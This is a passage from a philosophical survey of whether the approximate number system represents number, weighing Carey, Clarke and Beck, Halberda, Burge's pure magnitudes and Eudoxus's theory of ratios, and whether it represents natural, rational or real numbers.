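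Halberda's evidence includes a test in which more than 10,000 people aged 10 to 85 saw two collections of dots and chose the larger. Accuracy fell smoothly across four ratios but was still above chance at the hardest, 7:8. In a 1965 experiment by Rilling and McDiarmid, a pigeon that had to tell 45 from 50 was right about 70% of the time. Halberda allows that observers may drop to chance if they give up on hard trials, but this would not show that they cannot tell the numbers apart.

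Clarke and Beck add that people could in theory distinguish even 999 from 1,000, given enough trials. With a Weber fraction of 0.2, the formula predicts 50.14% correct, so an experimenter would need about half a million trials for that accuracy to be two standard errors above chance. No one has tested the formula near this ratio, so the claim is an extrapolation. But Carey's example was eight and nine, and the evidence on that pair is against her.

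Carey could correctly make the weaker claim that the ANS states for eight and nine overlap so much that we cannot reliably tell eight from nine in a single look. But the same is true of the visual states for 80 and 81 centimetres, and this overlap would be evidence against the ANS representing number only if the strong sensitivity principle were correct.

Carey's second reason concerns the successor function, which takes each natural number to the next one. The steps from four to five and from five to six are the same, but the ANS makes five and six harder to tell apart than four and five. With a Weber fraction of 0.2, people should be right 78% of the time with four and five, and 74% with five and six. Carey concludes that the ANS obscures the successor function and so cannot represent natural numbers. Clarke and Beck answer that this again assumes the strong principle. Even if having a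 successor is essential to every natural number, a system could represent some of these numbers without being sensitive to that fact.

The steps also may not shrink. They do in the logarithmic model, but in the linear model they are equal and only the noise grows. Since the two models predict almost the same behaviour, behavioural evidence cannot rule out a code with equal steps. Still, such a code would not give a child the idea that every number has a next one. Halberda, who thinks that the ANS puts all numbers in order, agrees that children may need other representations to arrive at the integers.

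### What Carey was denying

That last point may be all Carey wanted to establish. Barth and Shusterman, in *Numerical cognition needs more and better distinctions, not fewer*, point out that Carey never denied that the ANS represents number. Carey calls its states symbols of "approximate cardinal values of sets" and says it is beyond reasonable doubt that adults use them as number representations. On Barth and Shusterman's reading, Carey's arguments are about whether the ANS can supply an animal or a child with the concept of a natural number. The ANS cannot, because it encodes neither exactness nor the successor function.

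Carey's wording suggests that the ANS can represent cardinal numbers but not natural numbers. Burge found it hard to see how this could be so, because a cardinal number is the answer to "how many?" and mathematicians often identify the natural numbers with the finite cardinals.

Ball, in *On Representational Content and Format in Core Numerical Cognition*, offers Carey a solution by distinguishing between representing something and representing it *as* the kind of thing it is. Someone may see the colours of a camouflaged moth on a tree without seeing the moth as an object separate from the bark. On Ball's reading, the ANS represents numbers as cardinals but not as natural numbers, because nothing in how it works reflects the successor relation. On this account, Hume's principle defines what a cardinal number is: two collections have the same number if and only if their members can be paired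 off with none left over. Carey holds that this principle is implicit in the ANS's computations.

Clarke and Beck see no reason to think that the ANS is sensitive to Hume's principle, and they do not think it needs to be sensitive to either principle to represent numbers. Their first point seems right if sensitivity has to show up on a single occasion. When a collection of 20 is compared with one of 21, the leftover item breaks the pairing but barely changes the ANS state. If averages over many occasions are enough, the extra item does make a difference, but then the average state for each number also differs from the average state for its successor. Either way, it is hard to find a standard of sensitivity by which the ANS represents cardinal numbers but not natural numbers. Ball's distinction makes Carey's position consistent, but the facts about the ANS do not clearly support it.

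Beck endorsed both of Carey's arguments in 2015, as he and Clarke acknowledge. In a 2012 passage that Halberda quotes, Beck also wrote that two quantities become impossible to discriminate once their ratio passes a limit set by the observer's Weber fraction. In their joint article, Clarke and Beck cite Halberda against that idea and distinguish what a state represents from how it represents it. Once Beck accepted that distinction, he could treat the overlap between ANS states and their spacing by ratio as facts about how the ANS represents numbers, rather than as evidence that it represents something else.

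### Noise as a signal of confidence

Halberda also questions whether ANS states are imprecise at all. Psychologists usually draw the state for nine dots as a wide hump on the number line, and the width suggests that the content is blurry, such as "nine-ish, or maybe eight or ten". Halberda thinks the state represents one precise value, and the width indicates how confident the observer should be about it.

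Halberda supports this with an experiment that readers can try. If you close your eyes a few metres from a wall and walk slowly towards it, you become less and less sure how far away it is. Halberda expects that the brain's representation of your position spreads out, as it does in rats that run in the dark. You still expect to hit the wall at a definite moment rather than sink into it gradually, but you don't know when. Halberda concludes that the spread-out state carries two signals, an estimate of your position and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is, and that ANS states do the same for number.

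This shows that being uncertain about a position is different from believing that the position itself is blurred. It is less clear that the spatial system itself represents this difference. Adults know that bodies and walls are solid, which could explain why nobody expects to sink into a wall, whatever the spatial system represents. Similarly, an adult who glances at a crowd assumes that it contains some exact number of people, but this assumption could come from having learned to count.

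The evidence for a confidence signal is better than the evidence for a precise content. Confidence ratings in Benedetto and colleagues' adaptation experiment suggest that people have some access to how uncertain their comparisons are. But a system with blurry contents could produce the same result, because contents that overlap more would also be harder to compare. Halberda suggests testing whether observers look for more evidence when two numbers are close. If they do, that would show that they use their uncertainty, but not that they take it to be uncertainty about one exact number.

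### The same number, presented differently

Clarke and Beck, who do not rely on Halberda's proposal, hold that ANS states and learned number concepts both refer to numbers, but under different modes of presentation. Similarly, the ancient names "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" both refer to Venus, but people had to discover this. Taste may be another example. It plausibly represents the concentration of sodium chloride, but presents it as saltiness rather than as anything to do with sodium or chlorine.

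Peacocke gives an example that is closer to the case of number. Someone may know the length of a piano in feet and inches, look straight at a stretch of wall, and still not know whether the piano will fit. The measurement and the visual experience can present the same length in ways that the person cannot immediately compare. Similarly, a host who knows that there are 34 chairs in the next room may look at a crowd of guests and not know whether there are enough chairs for them.

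Clarke and Beck also explain how anyone could perceive a number, given that numbers have no location. Seeing a red apple involves seeing the apple as having a certain property, not seeing redness as a separate object. Similarly, the ANS might let someone see the apples on a table as being seven in number without presenting the number seven as an object.

Peacocke (2021), in *Distinguishing the specific from the recognitional and the canonical*, separates three properties that a mode of presentation of a number may have. Roughly, it is specific if it picks out one number rather than a range, recognitional if it allows someone to recognise that number when it turns up again, and canonical if it presents the number by what makes it that number, as a place in the series of numerals does. Peacocke's example of a perceptual mode is "that many *F*s", which is specific but neither recognitional nor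 canonical.

Suppose 23 geese fly over and someone thinks "that many geese". The thought picks out exactly 23, although the person could not name the number and might not notice if 24 geese came over the next day. Peacocke complains that other writers have confused non-canonical modes of presentation with non-specific ones. His complaint bears on the argument from imprecision, whose premise is that the ANS does not present 23 as the successor of 22 and whose conclusion is that it does not pick out 23 at all.

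But "that many" does not fully explain how the ANS can be wrong. If the geese themselves determine which number the thought picks out, the thought cannot be wrong about how many geese there are. Yet people underestimate the number of dots when lines connect them, so something in their ANS state must be inaccurate. A "that many" thought can be wrong when used to compare collections, as when someone thinks "there are that many ducks too" and there are not. Such comparisons may cover most of what animals and infants do with the ANS, but they do not explain what is wrong with an estimate of a single collection.

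### What "about seven" refers to

Clarke and Beck take no position on whether an ANS state represents a precise number, a precise number with a degree of confidence, an interval such as five to nine, or a probability distribution. The answer affects whether an ANS state and the word "seven" refer to the same thing.

Suppose an observer with a Weber fraction of 0.2 is in a state centred on seven when there are eight dots. If the state refers to exactly seven, it is wrong. On this view, the ANS is wrong most of the time. In the linear model, the noisy value for seven dots rounds to seven only about 28% of the time, and the value for 23 dots rounds to 23 only about 9% of the time. This is tolerable only if accuracy comes in degrees, so that a state that is off by one is nearly accurate. That is natural to say about distance, where almost every estimate is slightly off. Adding a degree of confidence,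 as Halberda does, makes the error more forgivable, but the state still refers to seven.

If the state instead represents the interval from five to nine, it is correct, but it is hard to say why the interval has those limits. The noise at seven has a standard deviation of 1.4, so the whole numbers within one standard deviation are six to eight, and those within two are five to nine. Weber's law gives no reason to choose one range over the other.

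A probability distribution has no sharp limits. The observer's state might give seven a probability of about 28% and eight about 22%, with the rest spread over other numbers. This state is good if, over many occasions, its probabilities match how often each number turns up. A single collection of eight dots does not make it true or false.

Ball, in *Sizes, Ratios, Approximations*, uses a similar case against Clarke and Beck. If a collection has nine items, it is correct to say that it has roughly eight and incorrect to say that it has eight. Since one description can be true while the other is false, they seem to differ in what they represent and not only in how they represent it. Ball anticipates the reply that ANS states have degrees of accuracy instead of being true or false, and that it is indeterminate which property they represent. Lyons (2021), in *Contents of the approximate number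 system*, likewise holds that the contents of the ANS are themselves approximate, although they concern natural numbers and the ratios among them.

The argument from imprecision fails despite Ball's objection, because on all four readings the state is about how many things there are, and exact numbers determine whether it is accurate. The objection does, however, challenge the claim of shared reference. If an ANS state represents an interval or a distribution, it does not refer to the same thing as "seven", any more than "some time after three" refers to the same time as "3:15". Clarke and Beck can still say that ANS states and number words both represent number, just as both phrases represent time. But they cannot stay neutral between the four readings and also hold that an ANS state and a number word refer to the same number.

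### Modes of presentation without a thinker

This vocabulary may also be unsuited to the ANS. Frege distinguished sense from reference partly to explain how a rational person could accept that Hesperus is a planet and doubt that Phosphorus is. On this understanding, a mode of presentation belongs to someone who can believe and doubt. But much of the ANS is sub-personal, consisting of brain processes that have no beliefs and of which the person is unaware. Jones, Zahidi and Hutto (2021), in *What are we doing when we perceive numbers?*, think that modes of presentation create serious theoretical difficulties. They agree that people perceive number directly, but would explain this without saying that the ANS represents anything.

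The worry applies more to these processes than to their results. A person who sees that one crowd is larger than another can reasonably wonder whether the larger one contains 34 people, so Frege's test applies in the ordinary way. Clarke and Beck can use a less demanding notion of a mode of presentation for a pigeon, or for a state that never reaches awareness. They explain the ANS's mode of presentation by its format, imprecision and role in computation, all of which a sub-personal state can have.

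The thinner notion is legitimate, but it supports their view less. Everyone in the debate agrees that ANS states differ from number concepts in format, precision and role. Calling these differences a mode of presentation assumes that the two kinds of state refer to the same thing, which needs independent support. Clarke and Beck admit that they have no general theory of content that would provide it. They suggest choosing referents from the things that science already recognises, and agree with Burge that a frog's visual system represents flies and not undetached parts of flies, because such parts play no role in biological explanations of what the frog needs and does. Brown, in *Positing numerosities may be metaphysically extravagant; positing representation of numerosities is not*, rejects the assumption that referents come from the things science recognises, because many representations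 in perception and thought do not straightforwardly refer to any of them. Without this assumption, Brown argues, the evidence is compatible with many contents other than number.

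## Numerosities, quantities and pure magnitudes as rival contents

The argument from imprecision fails, but this shows only that the ANS could represent number, not that it does. Several philosophers and psychologists have proposed that it instead represents something close to number. Clarke and Beck's main argument against these proposals starts from a feature that number has but quantities like weight lack.

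### One deck, four suits, 52 cards

A pile of playing cards is one deck, four suits and 52 cards, so its number depends on what one counts. The logician Gottlob Frege used this example to argue that number does not belong to physical things in the way weight does. In Frege's view, "there are 52 cards here" means that 52 things fall under the concept *card in this pile*. This also makes sense of zero. Venus has no moons, so the number zero has no object or heap to belong to, but it can still belong to the concept *moon of Venus*, which nothing falls under.

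Philosophers call number second-order because things have a number only relative to a sortal, a concept or criterion that determines what counts as one item. The number of items in a pile of playing cards, for example, depends on whether one counts decks or cards. Weight and odour are first-order, since the pile weighs and smells the same either way.

The dumbbell experiments suggest that the ANS responds to a second-order property, because joining two dots with a thin line changes what counts as one item and almost nothing else.

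In a 2019 study by Joshua Plotnik and colleagues, six elephants in Thailand compared amounts of food by smell. As the University of Hong Kong describes the experiment, each elephant had ten seconds to sniff two opaque buckets of sunflower seeds through holes in their lids. The experimenters then withdrew the buckets, presented them again with lids that opened, and let the elephant choose. The elephants chose the larger amount more often than chance. Their success depended on the ratio between the two amounts and not on the total, as it does when people compare dots.

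The university's account refers to different numbers of seeds, whereas Smithsonian Magazine gives the amounts in grams, such as 4 against 8 or 8 against 12. Both descriptions fit, because more grams of seeds are also more seeds. But nothing in the result suggests that the elephants registered the seeds as separate items. If the experimenters had ground the seeds in one bucket to powder, it would have held far more pieces, but an elephant judging by the amount of food it smelled should have chosen much as before. So dependence on ratio is not evidence of number in particular. On present evidence, the ANS differs from the elephants' sense of smell in that its output changes when the number of items changes but the amount of stuff does not.

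Aulet and Lourenco (2021), in *Perceived number is not abstract*, accept that the concept of number is second-order but deny that perceived number is. They cite illusions and other experiments in which perceived number depends on other magnitudes. This dependence is weak evidence for their conclusion, because a system can use area as a clue to how many items there are. However, the dumbbell result, in which estimates fall when lines join the dots, does not show that perceived number is second-order in Frege's sense. A system that could count only connected objects would also give lower estimates, but it would never treat one pile of cards as four suits on one occasion and 52 cards on another.

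The ANS seems somewhat flexible about what it enumerates. Teenagers in Halberda and colleagues' study had to make two estimates from one display, one for each colour of dot, and infants respond to the number of sounds and jumps as well as dots. Still, picking out the blue dots is easier than dividing the same material into new units, as people do when they switch from counting cards to counting suits. The evidence shows that the output of the ANS depends on a way of individuating things, but it is less clear how many such ways the ANS can use.

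### Quantical capacities

Núñez divides capacities that concern quantity into quantical and numerical ones. Quantical capacities, which people share with many other animals, include seeing at a glance that there are three things and telling a large collection from a small one. Numerical capacities are exact and depend on symbols, which people acquire from their culture. The ANS is quantical by this division, so Núñez concludes that calling it a sense of number is a mistake.

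It may be a mistake to call the capacity numerical in Núñez's sense, but that does not settle what it represents. A child who has never used a ruler can see that one stick is longer than another, and nobody infers that the child sees something other than length. For a conclusion about content, Núñez would need to add that nothing can represent number without symbols. One reason to think so would be that number itself came into existence with symbols for it, but then it is hard to say what the first symbols recorded, since a herder who cut one notch for each sheep already had a definite number of sheep.

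The word "quanticals" also does not supply an alternative content. Anyone who says that ANS states represent quanticals has to explain when such a state is accurate. If the explanation is that the state is accurate when there are roughly so many things, it already uses number.

### Numerosity

Psychologists more often say that the ANS represents numerosity. Clarke and Beck object that this word suggests a substitute for number without describing one. They also see a double standard, because psychologists do not add "-osity" to the names of other things that people perceive imprecisely, such as distance.

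This criticism surprised Barth and Shusterman. They use "numerosity" for a property of a stimulus, so an array with more dots has a larger numerosity. They use "numerosity representation" for a mental representation of number that refers to this property. They need a special word because "number" can also mean a numeral or a mathematical object. On this definition, numerosity is not a rival to number, although they allow that other psychologists may use the word differently.

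*Numerosities are not ersatz numbers* (Dutilh Novaes and dos Santos, 2021) defines numerosity differently, as the cognitive counterpart of cardinality, the mathematical notion of how many members a collection has. On this view, numerosity is a magnitude, and number is the scale people use to measure it. The ANS would be related to number roughly as a sense of warmth is related to degrees Celsius. Someone can feel that the bath is warmer than the air without representing degrees.

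The comparison with temperature fits cardinality imperfectly. The same temperature is 20 degrees Celsius and 68 degrees Fahrenheit, so the number depends on the choice of scale as well as the temperature. We have no such choice with a collection of eight dots once we have settled that we are counting dots. We can count shoes or pairs of shoes and get eight or four, but these answer different questions, each of which has only one answer. Numerals and counting are human inventions, but it does not follow that being eight in number is a fact about the scale rather than the dots.

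Whether cardinality differs from number also depends on what numbers are, and *Number Concepts* (Samuels and Snyder, 2024) describes several views. Some philosophers identify natural numbers with cardinalities, in which case a system that represents cardinality represents number. Frege and Bertrand Russell, on a common reading, identified the number two with the collection of all two-membered sets, which would be a much stranger thing to perceive than a cardinality. Others define the natural numbers by their order, or as positions in a structure, and on those views a system could represent how many dots there are without representing a number. Samuels and Snyder observe that psychologists usually adopt the view of Frege and Russell and rarely justify the choice. No experiment with dots could decide between these views, because they differ over what the word "eight" names in arithmetic and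 not over how many dots are on a card.

Carey called it a "merely terminological matter" whether we reserve "number" for the natural numbers and use another word for what the ANS represents, or use "number" more broadly. Barth and Shusterman are less sure. They think that a single word can hide questions psychologists want to answer, such as which representations children use when they learn the number words. On their account, children do not learn these words by linking them to ANS states. This concern is a good reason for psychologists to choose their terms carefully, but it is compatible with Clarke and Beck's view, since two representations of the same property can play very different roles in learning.

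### Comparisons and multitudes

Bermúdez (2021), in *The number sense does not represent numbers, but cardinality comparisons*, makes a more economical proposal, on which the number sense represents comparisons between collections and no property of any single collection. The proposal starts from the idea that two collections are equinumerous if their members match one to one. A child can pair every apple with an orange, and find that none is left over, without knowing how many there are of either. Bermúdez thinks that the experiments support only representations of such comparisons, and asks Clarke and Beck why anything more is necessary. Comparisons are much weaker than numbers because they cannot be used in arithmetic, for example by adding "more than those" to "fewer than these".

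The difficulty is that one of the two collections is often gone by the time the other appears. Xu and Spelke's infants saw card after card of eight dots before a card with sixteen, and Nieder and Miller's monkeys saw one set of dots after the other. To match the members one to one, they would have had to remember the earlier dots individually, and infants can keep track of only about three objects. So an infant that notices the change must have retained some information about the first collection before the second appeared. That information has to differ between eight dots and sixteen, and it is not itself a comparison.

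Bermúdez could say that the retained state has no content of its own and only contributes to a later comparison. This claim is harder to maintain when adults look at one collection and type how many dots they saw. One-to-one matching also predicts the wrong errors. Matching leaves one item over whether the collections have 2 and 3 members or 20 and 21, so it doesn't explain why the second pair is so much harder to tell apart.

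Marshall (2021), in *The number sense represents multitudes and magnitudes*, suggests that people perceive multitudes of objects. A multitude is the objects taken together, such as eight dots, and not their number. Marshall argues that this would explain whatever Clarke and Beck explain by the perception of numbers. Marshall also thinks that Clarke and Beck rely on a dubious empirical claim when they argue that people can perceive something second-order.

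The view that we perceive multitudes avoids the puzzle of how anyone could perceive an abstract object. But the newborns in Izard's experiment responded to whether a picture had as many items as a sequence had sounds. The sounds and the pictured items were multitudes with no members in common, though they could be the same size. An explanation in terms of multitudes therefore has to mention their size, which is very hard to distinguish from their number.

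### The Greek theory of ratios

The most developed rival is Burge's proposal, in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), that the ANS represents pure magnitudes. The idea comes from Book V of Euclid's *Elements*, which scholars usually attribute to Eudoxus.

The theory concerns quantities that one can add. Marshall (2023), in *Extensive Magnitudes*, explains that distances and areas have parts and can naturally be added, whereas temperatures do not have parts and cannot. Two sticks laid end to end make a longer one, but combining two buckets of water at 20 degrees does not make water at 40. Multitudes count as magnitudes too, because putting two collections together makes a larger one.

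Greek mathematicians needed a theory of ratio that applied to all such quantities, including pairs that no common unit measures exactly. The side and the diagonal of a square are the standard example, because no whole number of sides ever equals a whole number of diagonals. Eudoxus's solution was to compare multiples. Take two magnitudes of one kind, *A* and *B*, and two magnitudes *C* and *D* that may be of another kind. The ratio of *A* to *B* equals the ratio of *C* to *D* if, for all positive whole numbers *k* and *m*:

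- *kA* is greater than *mB* exactly when *kC* is greater than *mD*;
- *kA* equals *mB* exactly when *kC* equals *mD*;
- *kA* is less than *mB* exactly when *kC* is less than *mD*.

By this definition, 8 dots have the same ratio to 16 dots as 5 centimetres have to 10 centimetres. For any *k* and *m*, 8*k* is less than 16*m* when *k* is less than 2*m*, and 5*k* is less than 10*m* under the same condition. But the ratio of 8 to 16 is not the same as the ratio of 10 to 21. When *k* = 2 and *m* = 1, 8*k* equals 16*m*, but 10*k* is 20 and 21*m* is 21.

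The definition also works when no multiple of one magnitude equals a multiple of the other. Five diagonals of a square are longer than seven sides, and twelve diagonals are shorter than seventeen sides, so the ratio of diagonal to side lies between 7/5 and 17/12. Larger multiples can narrow this range as far as one likes. Marshall uses such comparisons to explain how a thinker who starts with rough perceptions of magnitude could come to represent ratios with unlimited precision.

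A pure magnitude has only the features that the general theory of magnitudes requires, and the theory does not specify whether it is a length, an area or the size of a collection. Gross, Kowalsky and Burge (2021), in *Representation of pure magnitudes in ANS*, describe its structure. Addition is commutative (*a* + *b* = *b* + *a*) and associative ((*a* + *b*) + *c* = *a* + (*b* + *c*)). Magnitudes also obey trichotomy, so for any *a* and *b*, exactly one of *a* < *b*, *a* = *b* and *a* > *b* is true. The structure does not include a successor relation, because the theory applies to lengths as well as whole numbers, and a length of seven centimetres has no next length in the way that the number seven has a next number.

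### The argument from economy

Gross and colleagues argue that the ANS represents pure magnitudes because this hypothesis is more economical. The ANS compares collections and can add them, and these operations apply to magnitudes of any kind. Nothing it does requires a step from one number to the next, so if psychologists should credit a system with no more structure than its behaviour requires, they should not credit the ANS with representing successors. Ball suggests, more tentatively, that a system that only compares, adds and subtracts might represent the sizes of collections without representing them as varying in discrete steps, since those operations also apply to continuous quantities.

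Clarke and Beck objected that pure magnitudes leave out the second-order character of number. Gross and colleagues answer that perception can use a sortal without representing number. It can pick out an aggregate, a plurality of things taken together, under a sortal such as *body*, and the ANS can then attribute a pure magnitude to that aggregate. When a line turns two dots into one body, the aggregate has fewer members and its magnitude is smaller. This explains the dumbbell result and why elephants sniffing seeds would be doing something different, since smelling an amount of food requires no sortal.

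Clarke and Beck reply that the structure of pure magnitudes is too fine-grained to support the argument from economy. By trichotomy, two magnitudes are either equal or unequal. Yet an observer who compares 20 dots with 21 is wrong nearly half the time, and the ANS is no better at distinguishing equal magnitudes from nearly equal ones. Eudoxus's definition also distinguishes unequal ratios, however small the difference between them. If the ANS's insensitivity to the successor function is a reason to deny that it represents numbers, its insensitivity to these distinctions should be a reason to deny that it represents pure magnitudes.

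The reply succeeds against anyone who requires a system to respect the whole structure of what it represents. Gross and colleagues can avoid it, however, by distinguishing between performing an operation badly and not performing it at all. The ANS compares and adds with errors, but no one has found it taking successors, even with errors. They could therefore judge economy by which operations a system performs, regardless of its precision, and pure magnitudes would still be the simpler hypothesis.

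Clarke and Beck's other reply is more damaging. Some kinds of magnitude, such as length, are continuous, and one kind, the sizes of collections, is discrete. Clarke and Beck argue that the discrete kind is natural number. Let *u* be the magnitude of a collection with one member. A collection with two members has the magnitude *u* + *u*, one with three has *u* + *u* + *u*, and every non-empty finite collection has a magnitude of this form. These magnitudes add and compare exactly as 1, 2 and 3 do. Each also has a successor, which results from adding *u*. If Gross and colleagues say that the ANS attributes magnitudes to aggregates under a sortal, the only magnitudes it can correctly attribute are members of this series.

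Gross and colleagues can still insist that the ANS represents the general kind without specifying the discrete species. Someone can represent a thing as coloured without representing it as red, even if every coloured thing nearby happens to be red. But that example works because the person could also represent something blue as coloured. The corresponding question for the ANS is whether its states ever apply to anything other than collections.

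### An imprecise unit of measurement

Buijsman, who also favours pure magnitudes, holds that any account of what the ANS represents should not involve numbers and should explain why the system is approximate. Buijsman explains the approximation using measurement theory, the mathematical study of how numbers are assigned to quantities. On this account, the imprecision lies in the representational vehicle, which has no fixed value for the unit of measurement.

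A varying unit of measurement could produce Weber's law. Suppose the system measures a collection of *n* things with a unit that averages 1 but varies from one occasion to the next, with a standard deviation of *w*. The result averages *n* and has a standard deviation of *w* × *n*, as in the linear model of the mental number line. The unit must also vary between the two collections in a single comparison. If both were measured with the same unit, 8 would always come out smaller than 9 and nobody would make a mistake.

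An unstable unit explains the errors well, but it does not favour pure magnitudes over numbers, because it would also explain the errors of a system that represents number. A shopkeeper who measures cloth with a stretchy tape makes errors that grow with the length of the cloth, but is still measuring length. Only Buijsman's other constraint excludes number, and that constraint is the point in dispute.

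### How far the dispute is verbal

When an observer looks at eight dots, Clarke and Beck hold that the observer's ANS state is accurate if it fits how many dots there are, while Gross and colleagues hold that it must fit the magnitude of the aggregate of dots, which also depends on how many there are. If both sides treat approximation in the same way, rearranging, enlarging or recolouring the dots could not make the state accurate on one view and inaccurate on the other. When only collections are considered, the disagreement is therefore largely about whether to call their size a number.

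The disagreement becomes factual if the same states also represent continuous quantities. Leibovich and colleagues suggested that people have a general sense of magnitude. If one state could represent the size of a collection on one occasion and the length of a line on another, "pure magnitude" would describe its content better than "number", because lines have no number without a unit. Showing that people associate more dots with longer lines would not be enough, since two systems with different contents can share a format. On Eudoxus's theory, eight dots are neither more nor less than five centimetres, so even a system with shared content could only compare the ratio between two collections with the ratio between two lines.

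The two sides also disagree substantively about method. Gross and colleagues assign a system the weakest content that supports the operations it performs. This policy seems to give the wrong result for vision. Vision compares and adds distances, and these operations also need only the structure of pure magnitudes, yet people see distances, not just magnitudes of some unspecified kind.

A defender of the policy could answer that vision links distances to directions, shapes and movements, which marks them as distances. That is reasonable, but the ANS's dependence on what counts as one item similarly marks its content as number. Gross and colleagues assign this dependence to the aggregate rather than to the magnitude, and their conclusion rests on that division. Without an independent reason to divide the content there, it is simpler to take the whole state to be about how many things there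 are. Their argument does establish that the ANS need not present number *as* something with successors, but Clarke and Beck already accept this.

### Does science supply the contents?

Clarke and Beck also choose number because they prefer referents that science already recognises. They argue that such referents let psychological explanations connect with those of other sciences. A biologist who explains why an animal avoids a larger group of rivals will mention the number of rivals. Nobody outside the psychology of number uses quanticals, or numerosities that fall short of cardinality. The case of pure magnitudes is less clear, since Peacocke argues that magnitudes such as distance have an essential role in causal laws, but such laws usually mention a particular type of magnitude and not magnitude in general.

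Brown objects that psychologists study minds that get the world wrong. Some past chemists believed that burning things gave off a substance called phlogiston. More often, a representation combines things that science distinguishes. Carey describes children and early scientists who did not separate weight from density, or heat from temperature. A cup and a bathtub of water can have the same temperature although the bathtub holds far more heat, and someone with a single idea for both will track temperature in some situations and heat in others. Insisting that the idea refers to just one of them would misdescribe how that person thinks.

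Brown also denies that psychologists apply a double standard to number. It is controversial whether representations of colour and odour pick out anything that physics or chemistry recognises. If they do, they may pick out an untidy set of wavelengths or chemical compositions, or a property definable only by reference to the perceiver. An "-osity" might therefore be appropriate for colour and odour too. Brown compares preferring an account because it connects psychology with biology to assuming that animals are perfect spheres so that biology will fit neatly with geometry.

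The objection shows that scientific respectability cannot settle what the ANS represents. At most, it gives us a reason to choose between hypotheses that explain the evidence equally well, and Brown thinks many do. For example, the experiments with sounds and dots exclude a system that always represents density, but not one that confuses number with density and size. Such a system might follow number when comparing tones with dots, because no other common quantity is available, and give number too little weight when comparing two arrays of dots.

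But proposing that the system is confused explains people's answers only if the proposal describes how it is confused. Clarke and Beck made the same demand of the sceptics who thought that people switch between area and dot size. Number already predicts the general pattern of people's answers with dots, tones and flashes, and the direction of the dumbbell effect. Anyone who proposes a mixture of quantities instead would have to specify how much weight each quantity gets in each situation, and then predict something that number does not.

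Brown suggests where to look for such predictions. Researchers could test whether size and density affect what enters the ANS, what happens inside it, or only the response. They could measure how strongly people respond to number and to other quantities across many conditions, allowing for a likely publication bias toward clear results over mixed ones. They could also look for errors of reasoning like those of children who confuse weight with density. These children draw conclusions about weight that would be correct only for density, and Carey inferred from this pattern that they have a single undivided concept. If the ANS confused number with density, people should make similar mistakes, for instance when they add collections that differ in how tightly the items are packed. It would count against Clarke and Beck if the size of the mistakes depended on the densities rather than the totals,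 but if people's sums stayed close to the totals, with the usual biases, Brown's hypothesis would be much less appealing.

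## Natural, rational or real numbers, and what format shows about content

If the ANS represents number, a further question is which kinds of number it represents. The rational numbers include the natural numbers and every other ratio of whole numbers, such as 7/2. The real numbers also include irrational numbers such as √2 and π, which no ratio of whole numbers equals. Clarke and Beck think the ANS represents at least the natural numbers, because it keeps track of whole items such as dots, jumps or tones. The dispute is about whether it also represents other rational numbers, or even irrational ones.

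### The argument for the real numbers

Gallistel and Gelman argued in 2000 that the ANS represents real numbers. Clarke and Beck reconstruct their reasoning roughly as follows:

1. Duration is continuous.
2. Nothing discrete can represent a continuous quantity, so the brain must represent duration with a continuous neural magnitude.
3. Experiments with rats suggest that the brain represents number with magnitudes indistinguishable from those for duration.
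4. So the brain represents number with a continuous magnitude.
5. The real numbers are continuous and the natural numbers are not.
6. So the ANS represents real numbers.

If a pigeon's number sense represents real numbers, it would mostly represent irrational numbers like √2. The rational numbers fit into a single endless list and the real numbers do not, so, in Gallistel and Gelman's words, "all but a negligible fraction" of the reals are irrational. This conclusion is strange because the discovery of irrational numbers was a major event in Greek mathematics.

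Stephen Laurence and Eric Margolis replied in 2005 that the argument confuses what a code is like with what it represents. Their first counterexample is the symbol "√2", a discrete mark that represents an irrational number exactly, so step 2 is false. Their second is a digital computer, which stores ones and zeros as continuously varying voltages but treats one range of voltages as a one and another as a zero. So even if number and duration share a continuous code, as step 4 concludes, the code could still represent only whole numbers.

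Step 2 also lacks direct support. Clarke and Beck know of no evidence that any animal represents √2 seconds rather than a duration close to it. Weber's law doesn't require a continuous vehicle either. Beck and the philosopher Corey Maley have each pointed out that the brain could represent number by how many neurons in a group fire above some threshold. That total rises in whole steps, but with the right noise it would produce the errors that Weber's law describes.

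A code's continuity and spacing are not enough to establish what it represents. For example, a brain could store eight as a value near the natural logarithm of 8, which is irrational, without representing an irrational number. The same applies to logarithmic codes in artificial neural networks.

Gallistel no longer endorses the original argument. *The approximate number system represents magnitude and precision* (Gallistel, 2021) proposes that brains, including those of insects, represent rational numbers with a significand and an exponent, somewhat as scientific notation does. Such a code can convey precision as well as size, because 4.50 × 10² gives the same magnitude as 4.5 × 10² but with one more significant figure. A finite code of this kind can write out only rational numbers. But inferring from this alone that the brain represents only rational numbers would repeat the old mistake,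 because a rational numeral can stand for an irrational number to limited precision, as when a calculator displays √2 as 1.4142.

In *Real models*, Dramkin and Odic (2021) give another argument that the ANS represents real numbers. They think that behaviour is a poor test of what the ANS represents and that we should trust the psychophysical models, which give ANS representations real-number values. In both the linear and the logarithmic model, the noisy value for eight dots can fall anywhere in a continuous range. But a statistician can use a normal curve as a convenient description of how a city's daily births vary without supposing that some days have 87.4 births. Dramkin and Odic therefore need a further reason to think that a state with the value 7.38 represents 7.38 dots. If it did, the ANS would almost never be exactly right, because dots come in whole numbers.

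### What format does constrain

People often use "analog" to mean "continuous", which makes Gallistel and Gelman's inference more tempting. Maley separates the two in *Icons, Magnitudes, and their Parts*, defining a representation as analog if some physical amount in it either rises or falls as the represented quantity rises, down to some resolution.

The second hand of a watch that ticks once a second is therefore analog but not continuous. It has 60 positions, and it stays in the same one for every moment between two ticks. Maley adds that this resolution is a property of the representation, not of time. A stopwatch that measures thousandths of a second represents the same thing as the watch, but more finely.

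A code's resolution limits how many contents it can distinguish. A second hand with 60 positions cannot have one state for 15.1 seconds and another for 15.2. Noise imposes a similar limit on a continuous code. In the logarithmic model, an observer with a Weber fraction of 0.2 can distinguish only about 24 steps between 1 and 100 if each step must be large enough to judge correctly three times in four. A perfectly continuous firing rate would not increase that number. But the limit does not determine whether the steps represent natural, rational or real numbers.

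Format also affects which computations are easy. In a logarithmic code, subtracting the state for 4 from the state for 16 gives the logarithm of 16/4, so ratios are easier to compute than sums. In a linear code, sums are easier. Whether format also restricts how states combine is more controversial. Beck argued in 2012 that analog magnitude states cannot recombine freely, as words can in sentences. Clarke (2023) argues in *Compositionality and constituent structure in the analogue mind* that ANS states do combine into larger structures with meaningful parts, although their format is analog.

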